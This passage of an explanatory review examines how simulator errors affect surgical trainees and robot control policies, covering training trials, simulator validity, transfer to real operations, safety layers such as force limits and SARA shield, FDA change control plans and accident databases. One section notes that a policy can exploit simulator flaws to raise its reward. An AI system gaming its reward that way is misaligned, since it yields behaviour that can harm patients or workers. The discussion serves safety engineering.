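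Both groups practised the same six exercises over two sessions, repeating each one until they scored at least 90 points twice. They repeated the four force-measured tasks between the sessions and again at the end, when 40 people remained in the robot group and 38 in the simulator group.

| Final test on the real robot | Peak force, robot-trained / simulator-trained | Average force while touching | Time |
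|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a flap | 2.4 / 3.2 N | 0.8 / 0.9 N | 59 / 64 s |
| Precise cutting | 1.8 / 1.9 N | 0.5 / 0.5 N | 161 / 176 s |
| Dissection | Lower in the simulator group | 1.2 / 1.3 N | 400 / 401 s |
| Suturing and knot-tying | 4.1 / 4.7 N | 1.2 / 1.3 N | 171 / 182 s |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the groups made similar numbers of errors. Still, ten of the twelve comparisons favoured the robot group, one was a tie and one favoured the simulator group. The twelve results come from the same people, so they aren't independent.

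The researchers did no power calculation to work out beforehand how many people they needed to detect a difference that mattered. They said they had no earlier data to base one on, and acknowledged that the trial may have been too small. If the reported p-values come from ordinary t-tests, they imply that the simulator group's true peak force in suturing could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 newtons lower to about 1.3 newtons higher than the robot group's. The trial therefore can't rule out that simulator training leaves people pulling about 30% harder.

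Both groups reduced their peak forces during the trial, and the researchers concluded that the training course improves tissue handling. That is likely, but the trial had no untrained group. Everyone performed the four real tasks three times, so some of the improvement may have come from repetition alone.

Training to a fixed score may also have hidden a difference between the methods, because slower learners got more practice. In knot-tying, the simulator group needed 8.1 attempts on average to reach the standard, compared with 5.3 for the robot group. In an exercise with rings, the averages were 5.5 and 2.5. Trainees regularly struggled with the simulated thread. The extra attempts could mean that trainees learn less per attempt on the simulator, or only that 90 points is harder to reach when the thread is difficult to handle.

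Both groups ended up using high forces by clinical standards. Each group's average peak force in the suturing task was more than twice the roughly 2 newtons that the researchers cite as a possible damage threshold for some tissues, such as the large intestine, in a suturing-like situation. The threshold comes from animal experiments, and the trainees were working on synthetic material, so the comparison suggests a risk of tissue damage but doesn't establish it.

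*Impact of extended reality on robot-assisted surgery training* (Bickford, Alruwaili and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of people new to surgical robots. Those who trained in virtual reality completed tasks about 0.95 standard deviations faster than those with no extra training. They were 0.65 standard deviations slower than people who trained on physical models, but the confidence interval ran from 0.22 faster to 1.52 slower. Virtual practice is evidently better than none, at least for speed, but the studies don't establish whether it is as good as physical practice.

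### Three simulators and groups of eight

*Simulator Fidelity Does Not Affect Training for Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (Saito, Endo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether more realistic simulators produce better surgeons, as would be expected if wrong physics teaches bad habits. The study, at Jichi Medical University in Japan, compared three trainers: a simple box with a camera and real hand-held instruments, a virtual-reality simulator for ordinary keyhole surgery, and a virtual-reality simulator with controls like the da Vinci's.

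The participants were 24 novices and 24 experienced surgeons, none of whom had used a surgical robot. Eight novices and eight surgeons trained on each device for as long as they wanted. On another day, they moved pegs and tied a suture with a real da Vinci. Two senior surgeons rated their performance using GEARS, a standard scale that covers skills such as depth perception and force control.

The choice of simulator made no significant difference to time or ratings, among either novices or experienced surgeons. The title claims that fidelity has no effect, but groups of eight are too small to establish that. A comparison between two groups of eight has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, which means the average person in the better group outperforms 93% of the other group. If the true difference were half a standard deviation,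 the comparison would miss it about 85% of the time.

Saito and colleagues calculated the sample size in advance, but they based it on the large differences between people at different levels of training. Novices took nearly twice as long as experienced surgeons to suture, a difference the trial detected easily. Two training devices that teach the same exercise are likely to differ much less. Still, the results make a very large advantage for either virtual-reality simulator less likely, which matters to a hospital choosing between a cheap box trainer and a machine that can cost over $100,000.

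In the trial, participants who had trained in virtual reality were more confident about their robotic performance after using the robot than those who had trained with the box. The difference was significant among both experienced surgeons (p = 0.012) and novices (p = 0.0003). This fits the worry about false confidence, because the extra confidence came without a measurable improvement in skill. But the virtual-reality groups may have been slightly better, by an amount too small for the trial to detect, in which case some of their confidence was justified.

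### What "validated" means for a training simulator

Manufacturers and researchers often describe a training simulator as validated. In surgical education this usually refers to evidence about users' opinions and scores, not to the comparison with new measurements that engineers mean by validation. Bhardwaj, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Training in Urology*, review studies of the usual kinds of validity. A simulator with the wrong tissue forces could pass any of them:

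| Kind of validity | Question | How a simulator with wrong forces could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do users find it realistic? | They judge mainly by appearance |
| Content | Do experts think it covers the right skills? | The exercises are well chosen even though the tissue is wrong |
| Construct | Do experienced surgeons score higher than novices? | Experience also helps with planning and camera control |
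| Concurrent | Do scores agree with another accepted test of the same skill? | The other test also gives little weight to force |
| Predictive | Do scores predict later performance? | People with good coordination do well in both |

Realism ratings are the weakest of these. Novices have no real operation to compare with, and even experts who use a robot without touch feedback can't feel whether the simulated force is right. Good graphics can also raise the ratings of a simulator with poor mechanics. The guidewire phantom, for example, got high realism ratings despite its unrealistic friction.

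Testing whether scores separate novices from experts is more objective. Schreuder, Persson and colleagues (2014), in *Validation of a Novel Virtual Reality Simulator for Robotic Surgery*, did this for the robot simulator that the Jichi team later used. They divided 42 people into three groups by robotic experience and had each person do three exercises twice. The result depends heavily on the exercise. In the Jichi trial, novices and experienced surgeons took almost the same time to move pegs with the real da Vinci, so even the real robot would fail this test, at least on that task.

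Fewer than half of the 33 chest surgery simulators in one review had evidence for any kind of validity, according to *From Thoracotomy to Robotic Platforms in Thoracic Surgery* (Piazzolla, Sampietro and colleagues, 2026), which cites the review.

### From simulator scores to the operating room

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Schmidt and colleagues found only eight studies on whether skills from robotic simulators carry over to real operations. Three of the four that examined transfer found that simulator training improved speed or technique in the operating room. Three others compared surgeons' simulator scores with their performance in surgery, with a pooled correlation of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.88). Simulator scores would account for about 5% of the variation in operating performance at the low end of that interval and 77% at the high end.

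More recent reviews are divided. *Training in robotic-assisted surgery* reports that in 37 of 45 studies, simulation performance was associated with better performance in the operating room. That count combines virtual reality with practice on physical models and doesn't show how large the benefits were. Medical Dialogues' *Systematic Review Reveals Virtual Proficiency Predicts Robotic Surgical Success* describes a 2026 meta-analysis by Singh, Rodrigues and Jenkins that supports wider use of simulators. Its analysis of human operations included few participants. Piazzolla and colleagues cite another 2026 meta-analysis, limited to randomized studies of whether skills learned in virtual reality transfer to physical tasks or surgery. Its combined result favoured simulation but was not statistically significant.

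These findings are compatible, because a simulator can predict how well surgeons will perform without improving their performance. A surgeon with steady hands may do well on the simulator and in the operating room without having learned anything from the simulator. A high correlation between the two performances therefore supports using a simulator to test surgeons, but showing that it teaches them requires a comparison with people who trained differently or not at all.

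Results in the urology studies are mixed. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe one study in which 11 trainees' simulator scores predicted how well they joined the bladder to the urethra during robotic prostate removal. They also describe a study of 12 residents that found no significant correlation between scores on a different simulator and performance in removing kidneys from pigs. Their review's summary nevertheless lists kidney removal among the operations that virtual-reality training improved. *Training on a virtual reality laparoscopic simulator improves performance* (Ohtake, Makiyama and colleagues, 2021) also tested 12 residents on kidney removal in pigs. Despite its title, it found no significant difference in operating time or tissue handling, only in a score for efficiency.

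Force control may be especially hard to teach. *Preliminary translational assessment of robotic surgery skills for vascular dissection* (Mazzotta, Gamberini and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical model with a silicone blood vessel inside artificial fat. A sensor measured how far the vessel stretched, and lights and a buzzer could warn the trainee when it stretched too far. Six surgeons who were new to robots practised on it five times, three of them with the warning lights on. They and six untrained surgeons then each freed a blood vessel from the surrounding tissue in a live pig.

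A reviewer who did not know which surgeons had trained gave the trained group an average GEARS score of 25.7 out of 30, compared with 21.2 for the untrained group. The clearest difference was in depth perception. The trained group also scored 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale for force control, the skill the warning lights targeted most directly, but this difference was not significant. The researchers did not randomize the groups, and two of the untrained surgeons but none of the trained ones operated on vessels supplying the liver. The result is promising, but differences between the surgeons or the vessels could explain part of the gap in scores.

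There is even less evidence about patient outcomes. Chu, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *A multi institution study on the association of virtual reality skills*, compared surgeons' virtual suturing with their patients' recovery after robotic prostate removal. Among expert surgeons, those who held the needle at a better angle and drove it more smoothly in the simulator had more patients regain bladder control within three months. This suggests that a simulator can measure something that matters to patients, but it doesn't show that practising on one would improve their recovery.

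### Practising one patient's operation

Surgeons can also rehearse an operation on a model of the patient who will undergo it. *Simulation-Based Virtual-Reality Patient-Specific Rehearsal Prior to Endovascular Procedures* (Nielsen, Lönn and colleagues, 2020) defines patient-specific rehearsal as practising the procedure virtually with the patient's own anatomical data. Other teams print physical models from the same kind of data.

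The scans show the geometry, such as where a tumour lies and how the arteries branch. They usually don't show how stiff the tissue is, how easily it tears or how firmly it sticks to its surroundings, so the model's builder has to choose those properties. *A Systematic Review of the Clinical Value and Applications of Three-Dimensional Printing* describes a 2016 study in which researchers made kidney models for ten patients with complex tumours. They took the shapes from CT and MRI scans and used a mixture of 70% silicone rubber and 30% silicone oil to make the models soft.

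In that study, surgeons took an average of 6 minutes 58 seconds to cut the tumour out of the model and 8 minutes 22 seconds, or 20% longer, to cut it out of the patient. The difference was not statistically significant, which the review summarizes as no discrepancy. But with only ten patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Even identical times would not show that cutting the silicone took the same force as cutting a kidney.

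Rehearsal is therefore better suited to deciding where to cut than to learning how hard to pull, and the available results fit this. In a review, Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a study of 25 patients in which surgeons practised on soft printed kidneys. The models improved the surgeons' understanding of the anatomy and influenced their decisions, but the reviewers rate the certainty of any benefit to patients as very low. In *Patient-specific mental rehearsal with interactive visual aids*, participants studied three-dimensional models and mentally rehearsed gallbladder removal. They made fewer errors than the comparison group when the anatomy was unusual, such as two arteries to the gallbladder instead of one. The groups did equally well when the anatomy was ordinary.

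Digital models can also help surgeons plan an operation without rehearsing it. *Impact of 3D Virtual Modeling on Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* compared 69 kidney operations that used patient-specific models with 238 that used ordinary scans. With the models, surgeons more often blocked only part of the kidney's blood supply. But the hospital introduced the models partway through the study and used them only for selected patients, so the surgeons' growing experience or the choice of patients could account for some of the difference.

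Surgeons may also trust a patient-specific model too much. A surgeon who recognizes every branch of an artery in the model has good reason to trust the route, but could easily assume that the modeled artery wall is equally accurate.

### People and policies as learners

People and policies probably respond differently to simulator errors. A trainee who sees a marble fall through a solid bowl knows that this can't happen in reality and has no reason to practise it. A policy is trained without that knowledge, so if the marble's fall raised its reward, training would reinforce the movement that caused it (simulator exploitation). Policies also get far more practice. The Dresden trainees tied a simulated knot about eight times, whereas policies often train in hundreds of simulations at once. That much practice can lead a policy to rare errors that a trainee would never encounter.

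People are more vulnerable to errors that look plausible. A simulated liver that is half as stiff as it should be still looks like a liver, so a trainee has no obvious reason to distrust it. A trainee who needs 90 points to move on also has an incentive to repeat whatever earns them, even if it would be bad technique in surgery. But surgeons later operate under supervision, where a colleague can correct a bad habit, while a robot policy that engineers no longer update will keep repeating its mistakes.

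Neither the Dresden nor the Jichi trial tested these ideas directly. The Dresden trainees struggled with the simulated thread but still sutured about as well as the other group at the end, which might mean they learned to ignore its faults. But they had also handled real thread in the earlier tests, and that may have corrected any bad habits.

A direct test would randomly assign trainees to two versions of one simulator that differ only in tissue stiffness, then measure the force they apply to the same real material. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% probability would take about 64 people in each group. Engineers could also train robot control policies in the two versions and test them on the same material, to see whether people or policies carry over more of the simulator's error.

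## Releasing the robot with limits and watching for failures

A robot can pass every test before release and later encounter a condition that its simulator modeled incorrectly. Manufacturers therefore add protections that work regardless of what the robot's policy commands. These protections don't depend on the training simulator, as long as engineers set and test them using real measurements.

### Limits outside the policy

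The simplest protection is a program that checks each command before the motors receive it. *Agentic RSR* (2026) describes one that checks the camera calibration and coordinate frames, and blocks any action that exceeds the limits for that robot and task or leaves a safe workspace.

| Protection | Simulation error it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit | Real tissue or parts are stiffer than simulated ones, so the policy presses too hard | A gentle cut in the wrong place, or high pressure from a sharp edge |
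| Speed limit | Simulated impacts were too soft, so the policy learned to approach too fast | Slow crushing, or a slow movement to the wrong place |
| Workspace limit | The policy drifts into areas it never reached in simulation | Harm inside the permitted area |
| Independent stop | Any error that a person or a separate sensor notices in time | Damage that happens faster than the robot can stop |
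| Detector of unfamiliar conditions | Real scenes or movements differ visibly from the training data | Wrong physics in a scene that looks normal |

A force limit also acts late. If the arm keeps moving at speed *v* for a time τ after reaching the limit, the force grows to roughly

$$F_{\text{peak}} \approx F_{\text{limit}} + k v \tau,$$

where *k* is the stiffness of whatever it is pressing. At 20 millimetres per second with a delay of 0.1 seconds, soft tissue with a stiffness of 0.3 newtons per millimetre adds 0.6 newtons. A metal fixture with a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre adds 200. A force limit that works well on tissue therefore needs a speed limit beside it if the arm could also hit something hard.

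Stops triggered by contact have the same weakness. Thumm and colleagues note that these stops react too slowly to reduce the first peak of force much. In the earlier example of an arm hitting a worker's hand, the force peaks about 12 milliseconds after contact, so a stop that takes 100 milliseconds can only shorten the squeeze that follows.

Workspace limits are only as accurate as the robot's position estimate. If a cable-driven surgical robot's estimate of its tip position is off by 5 millimetres, a boundary 3 millimetres from an artery may give no protection. A stop should also have its own sensor, because a fault in a camera it shares with the policy could disable both. Engineers also have to decide how a surgical robot should stop. For example, an arm holding a bleeding vessel closed should freeze rather than let go.

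### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A detector of unfamiliar conditions scores each moment of a run and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of runs, and its detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal runs. In 1,000 runs it raises about 59 alarms, of which only 9 are real. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms.

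Kim and colleagues warn that a detector calibrated for one task, robot and set of sensors may stop working when any of these changes. They also point out that how the robot should respond to an alarm must be decided separately. Doubt about an instruction may justify asking the operator, while a reliable failure alarm may justify stopping, backing up or handing over control.

A detector that learned what is normal from simulated images may flag every real operating room as unfamiliar. One trained on real images should avoid this problem, but it still can't measure how stiff the tissue is.

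### A safety layer tested on a real arm

Thumm and colleagues tested their safety program, SARA shield, on a Schunk LWA 4P arm. About 167 times a second, the program plans the next small step towards the policy's goal, followed by a braking movement that would stop the arm. It then calculates everywhere the arm and the person could be during these movements, assuming that no part of the person moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. If they could touch, it checks whether the arm could trap the person against a table or another part of the robot. It then compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact. If the energy is too high, the arm carries out the last braking movement that passed the check.

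For a trapped hand, the limit is 0.49 joules with a blunt tool and 0.02 joules with an edged one. By the collision formula given earlier, these limits correspond to peak forces of about 271 and 55 newtons.

The researchers drove the arm into a certified force gauge five times for each combination of four tool shapes and settings for five body parts. None of the 100 readings exceeded its limit. This is good evidence that the energy calculation works for clamping, but the collisions did not test whether the system can track a moving person, because the researchers had entered the position of the body part by hand.

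For free impacts, the arm hit a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kilograms, and the researchers calculated the pendulum's energy from the height of its swing. The energy was always below the limit. This test is weaker because the pendulum may receive only part of the arm's energy. If the two have equal effective masses and don't bounce apart, the pendulum receives a quarter, so an arm with almost four times the permitted energy could still pass. At higher speeds the measured energy was far below the limit, and the researchers suspect that the collisions were not fully elastic.

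The arm lost little working time to the shield. With a person working beside it, the arm covered 93.7% of the path it would have covered without protection, compared with 55.9% under an earlier method that stops the arm before any contact.

SARA shield doesn't depend on how engineers trained the policy, so it can protect people from a policy trained with unrealistically predictable simulated workers. But besides accurate tracking, it requires a map of the fixed surfaces around the robot and the correct tool shape, and it assumes that people don't push themselves into harmful contact. If a technician swaps a blunt gripper for an edged one without updating the settings, the energy limit for a trapped hand is about 25 times too high.

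### Safety layers designed in simulation

A safety filter can carry a simulator's error onto the robot. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, describe filters that change a command only as much as a safety constraint requires. One common type uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive while the robot is safely within the limit. In its basic form, the filter permits only commands that satisfy

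$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

so the robot has to approach the limit more and more slowly. The constant α sets how quickly it may do so.

Suppose the filter estimates force from how deeply an instrument presses into tissue. With a force limit *F*<sub>max</sub>, stiffness *k* and depth δ, the function is *h* = *F*<sub>max</sub> − *k*δ, and the instrument can press no deeper than *F*<sub>max</sub>/*k*. If the limit is 2 newtons and the simulated stiffness is 0.15 newtons per millimetre, the filter allows a depth of 13.3 millimetres. If the patient's tissue is twice as stiff as the simulated tissue, the force at that depth is 4 newtons, although the filter calculates 2.

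A force sensor largely solves this problem. When the filter uses the measured force, the same stiffness error makes the instrument approach the limit twice as fast, but the instrument doesn't exceed it if the sensor and motors respond quickly enough. Changes in contact are harder to handle. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single barrier function often fails when a robot moves between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding, because the equations of motion change abruptly.

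*SafeLoop* (2026) reduces the reliance on simulation by splitting the safety layer in two. A network estimates risk from camera images, and a separate program decides whether to move the robot back to an earlier safe position. The researchers retrained the network with labelled real images but moved the program unchanged from simulation to a two-armed robot. The program receives only four categories of risk, which limits its exposure to differences between simulated and real images. Over three household tasks, with 25 runs each, hazards fell by about 78% while task success stayed the same. Moving the robot back can prevent accidents such as a cup falling, but it can't reverse injuries or damage such as a cut.

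Simulated damage can also be useful during training. *OopsieVerse* (2026) used simulated damage signals to train policies that shelve a cereal box and pour water. On a real arm, unsafe behaviour fell from 75% to 15% of 20 trials. The confidence interval for the 15% figure is 5% to 36%, and the study counted only observable damage, which would miss most bruises.

### When task success transfers but safety does not

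Kim and colleagues argued in 2026 that a policy moved from simulation to a real robot can still succeed at its task while relying on a false safety assumption. It may place objects accurately but exceed force limits, or avoid collisions but leave too little room to recover. A safety layer may still work but intervene too late on real hardware.

Experiments published two months later support part of this argument. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies on household tasks and recorded safety violations, such as knocking over an object, separately from success. Among the policies they had trained further on safe demonstrations, 6% to 21% of successful simulated runs included a violation.

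They also compared simulation with a real arm, running each of 12 combinations of policy, task and conditions 30 times in both settings. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. The same unsafe behaviour, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, appeared in both settings, but simulation did not predict how often it would happen on the real arm.

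The low correlation is uncertain because, with 12 points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6. Half the combinations came from a task on which no policy broke the safety rule in the main simulated tests, so there was probably little variation to predict. An operator scored the real runs by eye, whereas software scored the simulated ones. Still, a manufacturer can't assume that a simulator predicts violations just because it predicts success.

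### Staged release and new tests

A manufacturer can give a robot more freedom in stages. In a hospital, the policy might first calculate movements without carrying them out while the surgeon operates, then act at low speed and force under a surgeon who can take over, and only later work within wider limits. A factory can first run a cell with nobody near it. The stage without robot movement can reveal perception errors but not contact errors, because the robot touches nothing. The manufacturer should decide in advance how many clean runs each stage needs and which events would send the robot back a stage.

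A hospital should count safety events per attempted task rather than per day, because a robot that mostly does nothing can look safe. After further training, one of Peng and colleagues' policies violated the safety rule in 37.3% of simulated runs, up from 16.8%. But it also touched the task objects far more often, and among the runs in which it touched them, the violation rate fell.

The number of human takeovers is another warning sign. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how many minutes a person had to take over a simulated window-fitting robot and at which stage attempts failed. A team releasing a real robot could track both. Fewer takeovers may mean that the robot has improved or that its supervisors have become less attentive, so a reviewer should also check recordings of runs in which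 nobody intervened.

Some changes should trigger new tests at any stage:

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper or factory tool | Contact shape, friction and carried mass | Force and pressure measurements, and the limits for that tool |
| Surgical instrument | Bending, grip and position errors | Position checks and phantom tests |
| Camera or lighting | Image recognition and alarm thresholds | Perception tests, including false alarms |
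| Physics engine version | Simulated results and fitted contact or tissue settings | Comparisons with held-back recordings, then the simulated tests |
| Retrained policy | Its movements and the detector's calibration | Simulated tests and new hardware trials |

A new engine version does not change a policy already running on a robot, but it matters when the manufacturer retrains the policy or relies on new simulated results. Retraining can change much more than the behaviour the engineers wanted to improve. Kim and colleagues warn that an update can shift a policy's actions, its confidence scores and the points at which safety software intervenes.

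### FDA change control plans

A US manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorization for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review specific changes in advance, so the manufacturer can make them later without a new application. The agency explained the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

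- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and installing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Planned changes must be specific and testable, and the device must keep its intended use. A plan for the hypothetical guidewire robot could cover retraining on new images from the same type of X-ray machine. Moving the robot from leg arteries to brain arteries would probably need a new application. A new gripper would not normally qualify because the guidance covers AI software. However, the FDA proposed in 2024 to extend such plans to medical devices generally.

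For a surgical robot, the most important recommendation in the 2024 text is that the manufacturer test how a software update affects the hardware it drives, and compare the updated device with both the original and the latest version. A higher score in simulation would therefore not be enough. The plan should also keep the engine version and settings the same across simulated tests, because otherwise a change in the simulator could look like an improvement in the robot.

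If an update fails its tests for a reason that the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the update. It may retest the update if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable when a sensor cable breaks, but a bad policy can pass by luck if it is tested repeatedly. A policy with a 10% chance of passing each test has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. A good plan would state what justifies a retest.

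The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan may need a new application and can face legal action. Under the 2024 text, manufacturers should also monitor safety and performance as they install updates.

### What accident records show

Published analyses of US device reports do not appear to include any injury traced to a simulation error. The reports come from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices.

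*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* summarizes an analysis of 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, over an estimated 1.75 million procedures. The most common specific problem was burnt or broken instrument pieces falling into the patient (14.7%), followed by electrical arcing (10.5%). System and software errors made up 5.0%, but that category does not separate out simulation errors. Surgeons controlled most of these robots directly, so a simulator could have contributed to these events mainly through training or planning.

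Robots for hip replacement depend more on planning. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 events in reports from 2017 to 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during the operation. Even if a report described a plan that did not fit the patient, the cause could be a poor scan or a shifted bone rather than an error in the simulated physics.

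The reporting system makes simulation errors hard to find. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* used 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023, which the FDA labels as death, injury, malfunction, other or not provided. These labels don't identify the cause of an event. One example describes a surgeon who misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, after which the patient died. That description would not show whether the surgeon had practised on a misleading simulator. Manufacturers can add the results of their own investigation, including a cause in the design or software, but they could report a simulation error only if they had looked for one.

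MAUDE also misses many events, so it cannot provide reliable injury rates. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* found that the risk of a reported injury was 29.9 times as high with the single-port da Vinci SP as with the X and Xi models, but differences in patients, operations or reporting could contribute to this gap. The study recommends registries that follow patients prospectively. These would help estimate injury rates, but they could identify a simulator's role only if they also recorded software and training history.

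Recall notices can be more specific about software. The FDA (2026) lists a recall of da Vinci 5 consoles because a new software version could make interface content disappear from external monitors. The notice does not identify which test missed the fault.

There also appears to be no published case of a workplace injury traced to a robot simulator. On OSHA Form 301, the US workplace injury form, employers record what the worker was doing, what happened, what the injury was and what object caused it. An employer could correctly write that a robot arm crushed a worker's hand without knowing that an engineer had chosen the arm's speed in a simulation with the wrong stiffness. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that simulation errors have caused no injuries.

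### What an investigator would need

Kim and colleagues recommend recording near misses, late handovers, abnormal contacts and tasks that succeeded unsafely, as well as accidents. To trace an injury back to a simulator, a manufacturer would also need to keep:

- the exact policy, its training data and reward, and the results of every test before release, including failures
- the physics engine and its version, with the time step, solver, contact settings, shapes, tissue properties and randomized ranges
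- synchronized recordings of camera images, joint positions, measured forces, the policy's commands and the commands the motors received
- every blocked action, alarm, stop and human takeover, with the thresholds in force at the time
- the tool's identity, wear, payload and latest calibration
- the patient's scans or the dimensions of the workpiece, and injuries that appear later
- for a robot under a surgeon's control, the simulators on which the surgeon trained and rehearsed

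The manufacturer also needs a working copy of the old simulator, because a list of settings may not reproduce its results on newer software.

With these records, an investigator could replay the robot's commands in the archived simulator and compare the predicted forces with the measured ones. A mismatch would reveal an error, but not that it caused the injury. The investigator would then correct the error and repeat the release tests. If the robot failed a test that it had passed before, the simulator would have contributed to a wrong release decision.

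Engineers would have to retrain the policy in both the original and the corrected simulator to find out whether the robot had learned the harmful movement because of the simulation error. They would need several training runs in each, because reinforcement learning can produce different policies even when the simulator stays the same. If the harmful movement appeared regularly with the original physics and rarely with the corrected physics, that would be strong evidence that the error had contributed to the injury.
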